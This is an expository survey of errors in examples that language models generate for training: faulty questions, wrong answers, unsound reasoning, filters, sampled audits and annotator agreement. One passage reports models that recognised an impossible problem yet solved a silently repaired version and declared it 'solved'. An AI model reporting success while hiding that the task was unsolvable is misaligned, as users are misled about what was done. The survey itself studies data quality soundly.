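# Errors in examples written by language models: measuring, filtering and living with faulty questions, answers and reasoning

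## What can be wrong with a generated example

A large language model is a program that is trained on a great deal of text and writes new text by predicting what comes next. One of the main ways to steer it is to show it worked examples. Each example has a question, a reasoning chain (the written steps, in words or computer code, from question to answer) and a final answer. For instance, the question might be how much a family pays for 5 cinema tickets at 8 euros each. The reasoning chain would be "Five tickets at 8 euros each come to 5 × 8 = 40 euros", and the final answer would be 40 euros.

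People used to write nearly all such examples, but language models now write many of them, mainly because writing them by hand takes time and skill. Shao, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Prompting*, called the manual work "costly and tedious" and had a model expand two, four or eight hand-written examples into a much larger pool. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, noted that a human author needs creativity to think up new tasks and expertise to solve them. They had GPT-3, a model from 2020, generate about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 inputs and outputs from 175 human-written tasks. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *DataGen*, put the cost at no more than 20 US cents per item, including automatic checks.

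The model that writes the examples is called the generator, and the trusted examples it imitates or alters are called seed examples. The generator is often trained on its own examples, as when Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on text it had produced.

A finished example can serve as a demonstration. It goes in the prompt before a new question, usually with several others, and the model follows the pattern. Shao and colleagues used eight at a time. The model is not trained on the demonstrations, so a bad one does no further harm once it is removed from the prompt.

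The two common forms of training use different parts of an example. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to reproduce both the stored reasoning and the stored answer, including any mistakes in them. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts at the question, a rule scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score depends on the stored answer, and the stored reasoning isn't used. In *Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an attempt earned 0.9 points for matching the stored answer, 0.1 for the right format, and nothing for sound reasoning. Under this rule, if the stored answer is wrong, an attempt that repeats the mistake in the right format earns full marks, while a correct attempt earns at most 0.1 points.

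### Three tests, taken in order

Most errors in a generated example are of three kinds: an invalid question, an incorrect answer or an unsound reasoning chain.

A valid question is clear, consistent and complete enough to fix its answer. An invalid question fails at least one of these requirements. It is unanswerable if no answer follows because its conditions are missing or contradictory. *Let's Verify Math Questions Step by Step* (Shen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines validity in much the same way, requiring clear conditions, no contradictions and a solution. Li and colleagues also require an answer that a grader can mark objectively, so they count meaningful but open-ended questions as invalid, along with any question the checker cannot judge reliably.

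Li and colleagues would reject the question "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" because 11, 13, 17 and 19 all fit, unless it asked for the complete list. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, deliberately used GPT-5 to write nearly 600 questions of this kind, and it accepts any valid answer. Both rules are reasonable, but they would give very different error rates, meaning the share of examples that fail a stated test, for the same set of questions.

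The question comes first because an invalid question has no correct answer, though a model may well still supply one. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, built 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a sound version and a version made physically impossible by changing one value or assumption. They gave both versions to 14 models without warning that a problem might be faulty. Some of the newest models rejected all 30 impossible versions. Three other recent models failed to reject the problem in 12 of their 90 combined replies to the impossible versions. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model named the flaw, solved a repaired version of the problem, and closed with the status "solved". In five of the 11, the remark about the flaw appeared only in the prose. A pipeline that stores only the final answer would lose that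 remark and keep a plausible-looking number for an impossible problem.

The chain of reasoning comes last because it can be wrong even when the answer is correct. For example, striking out the two sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the same method wrongly reduces 13/39 to 1/9. Long solutions leave plenty of room for such errors, and Liang, Qiang and colleagues (2025) note in *MathDebugger*, a collection of faulty mathematics questions and answers, that a solution with mistakes in its steps can still end in the correct answer.

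With tests in sequence, one data set can have several honest error rates. Suppose that a generator writes 1,000 examples and a careful person checks them all:

| Test | Failures | Out of | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question valid | 200 | 1,000 examples | 20% |
| Answer correct | 120 | 800 with a valid question | 15% |
| Chain sound | 68 | 680 with a valid question and a correct answer | 10% |
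| All three | 388 | 1,000 examples | 39% |

Whoever quotes 10% and whoever quotes 39% are both telling the truth about the same file.

In Wang and colleagues' study, one author checked 200 generated instructions, each with one input and output, and calculated every rate out of the full 200. The check found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, 79% of the inputs suited the instruction, 58% of the outputs were correct, and 54% of the examples passed all three tests. The error rate was therefore 8%, 21%, 42% or 46%, depending on the test. These figures are for a 2020 model and are weak evidence about current ones. The 58% is higher than the 54% because the annotator accepted the output in eight examples where the instruction or the input had failed. Li and colleagues avoid this by measuring answer accuracy only on questions that they have already judged valid and for which they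 could verify a reference answer.

The error rate also depends on how serious a flaw must be to count as an error. In another part of *Why Don't You Know?*, graduate students reviewed 592 questions written by GPT-5, accepted 497 unchanged, edited 67 and discarded 28. The error rate is 5% if only the discarded questions count and 16% if the edited ones count too.

### Votes, labels and filters

Most generated questions have no trusted answer. The usual substitute is a majority vote, taken by sampling several solutions to the same question and choosing the most frequent final answer. Agreement is the share of sampled solutions that give this answer, or *k*/*M* if *k* of *M* solutions give it. For example, if ten solutions end in 12 six times, in 15 three times and in 9 once, the majority answer is 12 and agreement is 6/10, or 0.6.

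Storing 12 as the correct answer makes it a pseudo-label, an answer that a model produced and that every later step treats as true. If the true answer is 15, reinforcement learning will reward the six solutions that answered 12 and not the three that answered 15. The formula also doesn't take the question into account, so ten solutions to an unanswerable question still have a most frequent answer, sometimes with high agreement.

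Li and colleagues study models that train in repeated rounds. In each round, the models write questions, label them by vote and train on the result.

A filter is any rule that keeps some generated examples and discards the rest. It can use agreement, a judge (a model asked whether a question, answer or chain is correct) or a hard check (a test by computation, such as running the code in a chain). Shao and colleagues used agreement, sampling three solutions per question and keeping the question only if more than half of them agreed.

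A filter's precision is the share of kept examples that are good, and its recall is the share of good examples that it keeps. If 70 of 100 examples are good and a filter keeps 60, of which 54 are good, its precision is 54/60, or 90%, and its recall is 54/70, or 77%. The filter lowers the error rate from 30% to 10% but discards 16 good examples. "Recall" can also refer to bad examples. Li and colleagues also report recall for invalid questions, which is the share of bad questions that a model rejects. In this example, it would be 24/30, or 80%.

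### Faults in questions

Faults have been classified most carefully in mathematics, where experts can usually determine whether a question has an answer. Liang and colleagues use four types of faulty question in MathDebugger. Shen and colleagues use five in ValiMath, their set of 2,147 synthetic mathematics questions. The two teams share several members. The table lists common faults alongside the types in both schemes. Examples in quotation marks come from the two papers, and the others are invented.

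| Fault | Example | Type in MathDebugger | Type in ValiMath |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing conditions | "A rectangle's length-to-width ratio is 2:1. What is its area?" | Lack of conditions | Completeness |
| Contradiction | A rectangle measures 6 m by 4 m and has a perimeter of 30 m. Find its area. | Contradictions | Contradiction |
| No solution | Find the whole number whose square is 50. | Contradictions | Contradiction |
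| One impossible condition | A triangle has an area of −12 cm² and a base of 6 cm. Find its height. | Contradictions (nearest fit) | Minimal domain |
| Ambiguity | Tom is 12 and his father is 40. How old will he be in five years? | Expression | None of its own |
| Unrealistic content | Fifty pupils spread evenly over 4 buses. How many ride in each? | Unrealistic | None of its own |
| Bad wording | Car go 3 hour speed 50, far how is? | Expression | Nonsemantic |
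| Surplus detail | A red car with a new licence plate drives for 2 hours at 60 km/h. How far does it go? | Expression | None of its own |
| Leaked answer | "The answer is x = 3. How did we get this?" | None of its own | Instruction |
| Stray instruction | "Please rewrite this problem so it sounds more natural." | None of its own | Instruction |

ValiMath's error types come from five checks, which Shen and colleagues run in order after splitting a question into its smallest separate conditions and its goal. The checks test whether it is a genuine mathematics question, free of stray instructions and leaked answers; whether the wording is clean; whether each condition makes sense alone; whether all the conditions can hold together; and whether they suffice to reach the goal. A question is valid only if it passes all five, and a faulty one is labelled with the first check it fails. For example,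 a question might state that *x* is an even integer and that 2*x* + 3 = 19, and ask for *x*. It passes every check, and *x* is 8. Replacing the equation with *x* = 2*k* + 1, where *k* is an integer, makes the question fail the fourth check, because no number is both even and odd. A question that asks for the sum of a polygon's angles fails the fifth check if it doesn't give the number of sides.

The schemes all include missing conditions and contradictions, the faults that make a question unanswerable. They differ more on other faults. MathDebugger's "expression" type includes surplus detail, such as the colour of the red car, which doesn't affect the 120 km it covers. A question can therefore count as faulty in MathDebugger and still be valid in the sense that it determines its answer. The bus question is a borderline case, because the division works and only common sense rules out its result,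 12.5. ValiMath's "instruction" type includes text left over from generation, such as a leaked answer. A question with a leaked answer can still be solved, but it is unsuitable for training because a model can copy the answer without working it out.

Sorting questions by hand into one type each also involves some arbitrary choices, as the teams' own examples show. Shen and colleagues put a number that is both an integer and between 2.5 and 2.8 under "single impossible conditions", though the problem is a conflict between two conditions. Liang and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with a question that asks for the original length of a rope cut in two. The question gives no lengths, so "lack of conditions" would fit just as well. Li and colleagues use yet another scheme, with separate labels for contradictions and for questions without a solution.

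The number of questions of each type in MathDebugger and ValiMath doesn't show how often each fault occurs in generated questions. MathDebugger has exactly 500 of each type because Liang and colleagues prompted models to write each kind of fault and balanced the result. ValiMath looks more natural, with 300 contradictions, 171 impossible conditions, 143 instruction errors, 115 incomplete questions and 119 cases of bad wording, against 1,299 correct questions, but Shen and colleagues deliberately raised the share of faulty ones. They generated 10,000 questions, and preliminary tests put the faulty share of such raw output under 30%. To save their annotators' time, they then had a model select about 4,000 questions, aiming for three faulty ones for every sound one. The faulty share of the finished set, 39%, reflects this selection, and the mix of types probably leans towards faults that the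 selecting model could spot.

*ErrEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists several faults in questions that a model writes about a given passage. A question can contradict the passage, fail to match the answer supplied with it, or ask for something the passage does not mention, such as who designed a bridge when the passage gives only the year it opened. In multiple-choice questions, the options can also be faulty. The automatic check in *Tempo-Zero* (2026), a method that trains models on questions about videos, requires exactly one correct option and a question text that does not give it away.

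The kinds of error vary by subject. Huang and colleagues had models imitate four well-known test sets. In the imitation of HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text, 43% of the errors were questions with more than one defensible answer. The other three imitations had no errors of this kind. In the imitation of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, 41% of the errors were wrong facts or sums, 39% were flaws in the question and 20% were bad formatting. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all the examples generated.

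### Faults in answers and reasoning chains

Liang and colleagues sort errors in answers to valid questions into three types: logic, calculation and expression. Each type could occur in an answer to the question "Three boxes hold 4 pens each, and 2 of the pens are broken. How many pens work?" A solution that begins 3 + 4 − 2 contains a logic error, because it adds the number of boxes to the number of pens in each. One that sets up 3 × 4 − 2 and gets 11 contains a calculation error. One that stops at "12 − 2" contains an expression error, because the method and arithmetic are right but the answer is unfinished.

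An error counts as a logic error if the first equation is wrong, and as a calculation error if that equation is right but the arithmetic after it is wrong. When a solution contains both, the earliest error determines the category. Liang and colleagues give the example of a solution that starts from an equation inconsistent with the question and later adds 5, 5 and 2 to get 10. This counts as a logic error, and the statistics do not include the addition mistake.

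MathDebugger contains 2,000 answers, of which 610 are wrong: 317 through logic (52%), 232 through calculation (38%) and 61 through expression (10%). Liang and colleagues did not balance these types, so the shares are closer to what models really do than the shares for questions are. But they still depend on how the dataset was built. The answers come from three models of very different strength, one with only 1.5 billion parameters, and the team kept only answers with a single type of error. Classifying answers by their earliest error also favours logic errors, because the set-up usually comes before the calculation. Of the answers to the easier questions, 20% were wrong, compared with 37% for the harder ones. The overall error rate also depends on what counts as an error, and falls from 30.5% to 27% if expression errors, where the mathematics was correct, are left out.

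The distinction matters in practice because a hard check affects the two main types of error differently. A computer that runs a chain written as code will not make arithmetic errors, but it will execute 3 + 4 − 2 and return 5 even if the question calls for a different calculation.

People make these errors too. Yang and Wang cite an audit of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a very difficult test with questions by human experts, that led to revisions of almost half its items. They also cite a review of FrontierMath, another expert test, that found wrong answers from the people who wrote the questions. Seed examples are therefore worth checking too.

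### Why generators write unanswerable questions

A model that can solve a certain kind of question can still write one of the same kind that nobody can solve. Shao and colleagues found this with a simple baseline, in which the model saw a few seed questions and wrote more in the same style. One generated question described 80 students who took a quiz with an average score of 75%, and asked how many scored 95% or higher. It resembles a real statistics exercise, but the average doesn't determine the answer. If all 80 students scored 75%, the answer is none, but if 60 scored 100% and the rest scored zero, the average is still 75% and the answer is 60. Another question asked for the average of a 4 × 4 grid of whole numbers between 0 and 255 without giving the numbers.

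The likely explanation is that a generator can imitate the form of a question without solving it. It writes from left to right, and each phrase only has to be plausible after the one before. It can therefore write a question without doing the calculation that would show whether the stated facts determine an answer. Shao and colleagues suggest that ill-formed questions may arise because the process writes them without regard to their reasoning chains. Their experiments support this explanation, since flawed questions became far more common when they removed the step in which the model drafts a solution before writing the question. Contradictions plausibly arise in the same way. For example, a perimeter of 30 m is plausible for a rectangle, and the generator would have to add up the sides to find that it contradicts sides of 6 m and 4 m.

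Telling the generator to think first does not reliably prevent faulty questions. Li and colleagues used an instruction from earlier work that asks the model to design the problem step by step in private and to supply a final answer with it, but many of the resulting questions were still invalid.

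## Estimating the error rate from a sample checked by hand

The error rate of a large generated set nearly always comes from a sample. People check a few dozen or a few hundred examples, and the share that fails serves as an estimate for the rest. A sound check goes roughly as follows:

1. Write down the test and the exact set it applies to.
2. Draw examples from that set at random.
3. Have annotators solve each question before they look at the stored answer.
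4. Give each example to two annotators who work separately, and let an expert settle their disagreements.
5. Report the number of failures, the annotators' agreement and a confidence interval.

None of this is difficult, but few published audits do all of it.

### Fixing the test and the set

A stricter test can change the error rate considerably. *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs* (Hosen, 2025) sampled 40 random answers from a training set in which Gemini 1.0 Pro, an early Google model, advises students who want to study abroad. A model checked the answers against outside sources. Clearly false or invented claims appeared in 11 of the 40 answers, or 27.5%. Including less certain errors, such as a wrong accreditation body, raises the count to 16, or 40%. The same set had passed every automatic check of its format, and a search had found no duplicate conversations, but none of these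 checks tested whether the advice was true.

Where in the pipeline the sample is taken matters just as much. Xie, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *QUEST*, built training tasks for AI agents that answer questions by searching the web. Each task has a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer meets. For tasks with checkable answers, a model also wrote a program to grade answers against the rubric. Four graduate students checked 50 of these programs. Two would not run, and six (12%) applied the rubric wrongly, for example by adding criteria that the task never mentioned. For fine-tuning, the team then kept only the tasks on which another model had earned full marks. Ten annotators checked 100 of the remaining tasks and found three programs (3%) with faults of any kind. The 3% figure describes the data that the model trained on, but anyone who reuses the generator without the filter should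 expect a rate closer to 12%.

Sometimes a team replaces the set it audited. For *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) had one clinician check 60 items from an early version of a medical training set. The clinician rejected 10 of them (17%), and the team changed its pipeline to prevent the faults. That is a good use of an audit, but the 17% applies only to the early version, and the final version has no human-checked error rate.

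The error rate also depends on the unit counted, so the unit must be specified. In *Agent-R²* (2026), a set of synthetic office tasks, each task has its own rubric with several items. The paper reports a check of 100 tasks in which 99.8% of the rubric items were valid and two were wrong. If the two wrong items belong to different tasks, 2% of the checked tasks have a faulty rubric. That is ten times the rate per item, and it is the relevant rate for someone who trains on whole tasks.

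A similar problem arises when an audit applies several checks and reports each result separately. For *X-Coder*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) checked 150 synthetic programming tasks, each with a solution and a set of tests. They had obtained the tests' expected outputs by running several model-written solutions and taking a majority vote. Of the tasks, 10.0% were not well defined, 12.7% had a wrong solution, and 12.7% had wrong expected outputs. Given only these figures, the share of tasks with at least one fault could be anywhere from 12.7%, if the faults overlapped as much as possible, to 35.3%, if no task had more than one. An auditor who records every verdict for each example can also report the share with at least one fault, without any further checking.

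### Drawing the sample

In a simple random sample, every example has the same chance of being picked. A short script can draw one by shuffling the file and taking the first 200 entries. A sample of 200 estimates the error rate with almost the same precision for a set of a million examples as for a set of 10,000.

When a sample isn't random, the reason is usually convenience. For *ResearchMath-14K* (2026), a collection of research-level mathematics problems, four doctoral students each received about 1,000 problems and reviewed the ones they felt familiar enough with. They gave the top mark for well-posedness to 93.5% of the problems they reviewed. That figure can't safely be applied to the whole collection, because problems that look familiar to a reviewer may also be clearer than average. Letting reviewers choose is reasonable, since a number theorist may be unable to vouch for a problem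 in topology, but it would be safer to sort the problems by field first and give each reviewer a random sample from their own.

Examples used to improve the generator's prompt are also unsuitable for estimating the error rate. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write questions in the style of DROP, a reading test that asks about quantities in a passage. One of the researchers checked 16 questions after each promising revision of the prompt. All 16 from the final prompt were valid, but in a sample of about 100, only 88.7% were.

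Chance alone could explain that drop. If 11.3% of questions are faulty, a batch of 16 has about a 15% chance of containing no faulty ones. Someone who tries many prompts and stops at the first perfect batch will fairly often get one by luck. Estimating the error rate on a new sample, separate from the examples used for tuning, avoids this problem.

Examples can also be less independent than they look. In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 turn known mathematics problems into templates, each with a program that computes the answer, so that one template yields many questions with different numbers. Expert auditors accepted all 220 of the questions they checked. Eleven of these only restated the original problem, because no template for it had passed the automatic checks, so Cheng and colleagues calculated from the other 209.

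The true error rate could still be above zero when a sample of 209 questions has no errors. The usual upper limit is 1.4%, the rate at which such a sample would turn up 5% of the time. (For a sample of *n* with no errors, the limit is approximately 3/*n*.) But the 209 questions came from only 149 templates, and a mistake in a template could affect every question made from it. Counting each template once raises the limit to 2.0%. The same caution applies to any set with several examples per seed, document or topic.

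### Solving first

An annotator who reads the stored solution before thinking about the question may find every step plausible and miss that a number the solution uses is missing from the question. Someone who tries to solve the question without the solution will notice when they need that number.

After several rounds of piloting for MathDebugger, Liang and colleagues had annotators solve each question, decide whether it was valid, and only then name the type of fault and write a justification. When reviewing an answer, annotators checked the question first. Cheng and colleagues also hid the program that had computed the answer. Their auditors solved the question as a test-taker would see it, then compared their result with the program's. If the results differed, a senior auditor decided, and the team rejected any example that remained in dispute.

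A team that counts disputed examples as errors will report more errors than one that gives them the benefit of the doubt, so auditors should report how they treated disputed examples and how many there were.

### Two annotators, and how far they agree

One annotator's error rate depends partly on that annotator. A second one, working separately, makes it possible to estimate how much.

The share of examples on which two annotators give the same verdict can be high by chance. If each passes 98% of examples at random, they will agree about 96% of the time. Xie and colleagues report that their annotators agreed on more than 95% of verdicts, but with pass rates between 96% and 100%, this is close to what random verdicts would produce.

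Kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Fleiss' kappa is a version that also works for more than two annotators.

A case from Gill and colleagues shows why the correction matters. Besides the check by one of the researchers, 16 outside specialists in language processing assessed 32 of the generated DROP questions. The published percentages are enough to work out the counts:

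| | Outsider: valid | Outsider: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher: valid | 22 | 5 |
| Researcher: invalid | 4 | 1 |

The researcher accepted 27 of the 32 questions (84%) and the outsiders accepted 26 (81%), but these similar rates don't show that the two checks confirmed each other, because they mostly rejected different questions. Of the ten questions that at least one check rejected, both rejected only one. They gave the same verdict on 23 questions, or 71.9%. By chance, they would agree on 71.5%, which is 0.844 × 0.812 for both saying "valid" plus 0.156 × 0.188 for both saying "invalid". Kappa is therefore (0.719 − 0.715) / (1 − 0.715), or about 0.01, which means that they agreed barely more often than expected by chance.

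For the CondaQA questions, kappa is slightly below zero. The sample had only 32 questions, and the outsiders saw each generated question next to a human-written one, which may have changed their standard. Still, a filter or judge tuned to the researcher's verdicts would have predicted the outsiders' verdicts poorly.

When faults are rare, a handful of disagreements can pull kappa down sharply. Fensore, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?*, had two annotators rate the answers to 110 generated questions about web pages on a scale from 0 to 3. They counted 98.2% of the answers as acceptable, meaning a score of 2 or more, but kappa for the scores was only 0.47. This may be partly because annotators could disagree over whether an answer deserved a 2 or a 3 while both accepting it. So it's best to report kappa for the verdict used to calculate the error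 rate (here, acceptable or not), along with the raw counts, as in the small table above.

A low kappa can also mean that the test is too vague. In *A Multi-Agent Approach to Validate and Refine LLM-Generated Personalized Math Problems* (2026), three annotators judged school problems that a model had adapted to topics such as sports. Kappa was 0.31 for whether a problem was realistic, 0.10 for whether it was readable and 0.02 for whether it was authentic. The readability figure may be low because few problems were unreadable. For authenticity, the annotators probably understood the term differently, and a larger sample would only measure their disagreement more precisely. They would need a clearer definition and a few worked cases to practise on before anyone counted errors.

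Liang and colleagues got much higher agreement with definite rules. On whether a question was valid, kappa was 0.88 for easy questions and 0.72 for hard ones. On whether an answer was correct, it was 0.87 and 0.76. It varied more by type of error, from 0.91 for calculation errors in easy answers down to 0.69 for contradictions in hard questions. That order makes sense, since anyone can check a calculation by repeating it but may need several steps of algebra to find a contradiction.

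### The interval: 2 errors against 6

Shao and colleagues compared their full method of generating school word problems, in which the model drafts a solution first, with a baseline that only imitates seed questions. They checked 25 random examples from each and reported error rates of 8% for the full method and 24% for the baseline. Those rates correspond to 2 and 6 faulty examples, so the apparent threefold difference is based on only eight errors.

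A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are compatible with such a count. The method behind it captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 samples. The textbook formula takes the observed rate *p* and adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For 2 errors in 25, it gives −3% to 19%, and a negative error rate is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this and works well for small samples:

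(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

For 2 errors in 25 (*p* = 0.08, *n* = 25), the interval is centered on 13.6% and extends 11.4 points each way, from about 2% to 25%. For 6 errors in 25, it runs from about 11% to 43%. The two intervals overlap from about 11% to 25%.

Overlapping intervals do not settle whether two rates differ, so the comparison needs a separate test. Fisher's exact test suits small counts. If the 50 examples, 8 of them faulty, were shuffled and dealt into two piles of 25, the faulty ones would split at least as unevenly as 2 and 6 about a quarter of the time, so the p-value is about 0.25. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

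The sample is too small to establish that the full method is better, but a large improvement is quite possible. The interval for the difference runs from about 5 points in the baseline's favour to 36 points in the full method's favour. Shao and colleagues also don't describe the annotators or divide the errors in these two samples into faulty questions, wrong answers and unsound chains.

If the true error rates are 8% and 24%, an auditor needs to check about 82 examples per method to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference (80% power), or about 94 with Fisher's test, which is more cautious. With 25 per method, the chance is at most one in three. Smaller differences take many more examples to detect, about 260 per method if the true rates are 8% and 16%.

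Estimating a single rate takes fewer examples than making a comparison, but halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many examples. If 10% of the sample fails, the interval is 6% to 17% with 100 examples, 7% to 13% with 400 and 8% to 12% with 1,000. For most purposes, 100 to 200 examples will show whether a set has a serious problem. A larger sample is worthwhile mainly when a decision depends on a few percentage points.

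The interval accounts only for random variation in which examples are sampled, not for careless annotators, a biased sample or a vague test of what counts as an error. In the DROP case, a sample of 10,000 questions would have given a very narrow interval around an estimate that another expert might disagree with.

### What careful annotation takes

Thorough checking for MathDebugger took two months and about $50,000. Liang and colleagues recruited 30 graduate students in science and engineering and 10 reviewers. Candidates needed good English, a high score in their university entrance mathematics exam and completed core courses in mathematics. Two reviewers independently checked every label, and experts settled the remaining disagreements. The team discarded all the work of any annotator whose accuracy against the settled labels was below 90%.

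The finished collection has 4,000 questions and 2,000 answers, so each item cost a little over $8. At that price, an adequate comparison of the two ways of writing word problems, with 82 examples of each, would cost about $1,400, which is little compared with the cost of training on a bad set. Finding people who can do the work may be harder than paying for it.

A single task in *QUEST* can have more than 100 rubric items and over 2,000 lines of grading code, and Xie and colleagues report that such a task took more than an hour to inspect. An audit of 100 such tasks, with two annotators each, would need over 200 hours of skilled work. The time required probably explains why many audits of complex tasks stop at 50 or 100 examples.

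Reading the failures often reveals their causes as well as the error rate. In *X-Coder*, 94% of the wrong expected outputs came from tasks that specified a function without saying how a program should read its input or print its result. The tests for these tasks expected an empty output. A simple rule could find all of these cases, and Wu and colleagues added one before they built the final training set. An audit that recorded only "pass" or "fail" would have missed this cause, so annotators should write down the reason for each rejection.

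### Published audits side by side

Two audits from 2022 often serve as reference points. Wang and colleagues checked 200 Self-Instruct examples and found at least one fault in 92 of them (46%). For *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) had a later GPT-3 model write general instructions with inputs and outputs, and found that 87 of 200 examples (43.5%) were faulty. Of these, 9 had an incomprehensible instruction, 35 had an input that did not fit the instruction, and 43 had a wrong output. With only 200 examples in each audit, the difference between the two error rates could easily be due to chance.

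The table lists these alongside later audits. Each rate is the share of examples that failed, and the intervals are 95% Wilson intervals calculated from the counts.

| Audit | Task | Generator | Sample | Test and error rate | Interval | Filter before the check | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | General instructions | GPT-3 | 200 | Any fault: 46% | 39–53% | Near-duplicates, certain keywords and simple rules for invalid output | One author |
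| Honovich and colleagues | General instructions | Later GPT-3 model | 200 | Any fault: 43.5% | 37–50% | Format and duplicates only | Research team |
| Shao and colleagues, full method | School word problems | InstructGPT | 25 | Any error: 8% | 2–25% | Majority vote | Not described |
| Shao and colleagues, baseline | School word problems | InstructGPT | 25 | Any error: 24% | 11–43% | Majority vote | Not described |
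| Hosen | Study-abroad advice | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 40 | Clear factual error: 27.5% | 16–43% | Format and duplicates only | A model, using outside sources |
| Gill and colleagues, DROP | Questions on quantities | GPT-4 Turbo | About 100 | Question breaks guidelines: 11% | 6–19% | Model-based | One author |
| Gill and colleagues, CondaQA | Questions on negation | GPT-4 Turbo | 114 | Question breaks guidelines: 27% | 20–36% | Model-based | One author |
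| Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues | Medical questions and answers | gpt-oss-120b in the final version | 60 | Item rejected: 17% | 9–28% | Early version, before later fixes | One clinician |
| Wu and colleagues | Competitive programming | o3-mini for tasks, two other models for solutions | 150 | Task poorly defined: 10% | 6–16% | Votes and a trial by GPT-5 | People, not described |
| Wu and colleagues | Same | Same | 150 | Solution wrong: 12.7%; expected outputs wrong: 12.7% | 8–19% each | Same | Same |
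| Fensore and colleagues | Questions on web pages | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 110 | Answer not acceptable: 1.8% | 0.5–6% | None reported | Two annotators |
| Xie and colleagues | Web research, checkable answers | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 100 | Question faulty: 1%; grading program faulty: 3% | 0–5%; 1–8% | Several, strict | Ten annotators |
| Cheng and colleagues, new numbers | Competition mathematics | GPT-5 | 209 | Question or answer faulty: 0% | 0–2% | Automatic checks | Six PhD-level auditors |
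| Cheng and colleagues, harder versions | Competition mathematics | GPT-5 | All 2,299 | Question or answer faulty: 25% | None needed | Automatic checks | Six PhD-level auditors |

The rates run from 0% to 46%, and an average of them would be meaningless. The best evidence for this comes from Cheng and colleagues, who used the same generator, group of auditors and main test throughout. The auditors found no errors when GPT-5 changed only the numbers and wording of a known problem, but a quarter of the results failed when it altered the calculation to make the problem harder. The failure rate also depended on the source. It was 10% for versions of problems from AIME 2024 II, an American school competition, 27% for a harder collection called Beyond-AIME and 36% for AMO-Bench, a set of olympiad problems. When a judge picked out the hardest AMO-Bench versions, 46% failed. A team that tested its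 generator only on easy problems would badly underestimate its error rate on olympiad problems.

Model-written solutions show the same pattern even more strongly. For *ResearchMath-14K*, two recent models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each assessed 1,000 solutions from several sets. They marked 1.3% and 5.7% of the solutions as incorrect on an existing mathematics training set, and 65.5% and 84.2% on research-level problems. A rate counted by a model needs correcting for that model's own mistakes, but no plausible correction would remove a difference that large. The two models also differed by almost 19 points on the research problems, so the measured rate depends on which model does the judging.

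The error rates in the table fall from near 50% in 2022 to a few per cent in 2026. Generators improved over that time, but the later sets also went through stricter filters, and their tasks and tests are different, so the table can't show how much of the fall is due to better generators. None of the audits isolated the generator's effect, which would require giving an old model and a new one the same task, skipping the filters, and having the same annotators check the mixed results without knowing which model wrote what.

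The table does show that a recent generator and a filter don't guarantee a clean set, since three of the 2026 audits found error rates of 10% or more. Very low rates came from sets with strict filters or easily checked answers, or from tests that most answers could pass. For a new set, the published figures are useful mainly for planning how many examples to check. If similar tasks had an error rate of 10%, 25 examples will be too few to learn much, and 200 will be a reasonable start.

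Human-written examples belong in the sample as well, where they exist. Gill and colleagues mixed questions from the original DROP and CondaQA into their outside check without saying which were which. The outsiders rejected 19% of the generated DROP questions and 22% of the human-written ones, and for CondaQA they rejected 35% and 42%. With only 31 or 32 questions in each group, these differences are well within chance. But because the outsiders rejected human-written questions about as often, much of the generated questions' error rate may reflect how strictly they read the guidelines. If they had checked only generated questions, the model would have seemed responsible for all of it.

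## Using a model as judge of questions and answers

Careful checking by people can cost several dollars per example, so nobody checks a set of a million that way. A model can judge the whole set for far less, but the reliability of its verdicts depends on what it has to decide, which model it is and whose work it is judging.

The simplest method is to show the model an example and ask whether it is correct. This takes one short prompt, but the prompt doesn't specify what "correct" covers. A method that takes more work splits the question into its conditions and its goal, and asks the model something narrower about each.

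Another option is to have the model solve the question without seeing the stored answer, and compare the two answers. As with human annotators, this keeps a plausible stored solution from swaying the verdict. But a mismatch doesn't show which answer is wrong, and a match can mean that both answers contain the same mistake. A match is also weak evidence that the question is valid, since models often answer invalid questions. Some teams also assume that a task is faulty if a very strong solver can't solve it.

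Whether judging is easier than solving depends on the subject. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025), 37 open models solved problems from nine test sets and judged each other's answers. Judges were most useful for mathematics and logic puzzles. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, takes far less work than solving one. Judges were less useful for factual questions, where checking an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it.

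### Five checks on one question

Shen and colleagues turned the method of narrow questions into a procedure called MathQ-Verify, which applies the five checks behind ValiMath's error types. Here is an example question: "A school sells 120 tickets for a play. Adult tickets cost 8 euros and child tickets cost 5 euros. The school takes 720 euros. How many adult tickets did it sell?"

A model first lists the conditions (120 tickets, the two prices and the takings) and the goal (the number of adult tickets). It then runs the checks in order. For each check, the last column of the table shows a change that would make the question fail.

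| Check | What the model has to decide | A change that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Is this a genuine mathematics question, with no stray instruction or leaked answer? | Add "The answer is 40. Explain why." |
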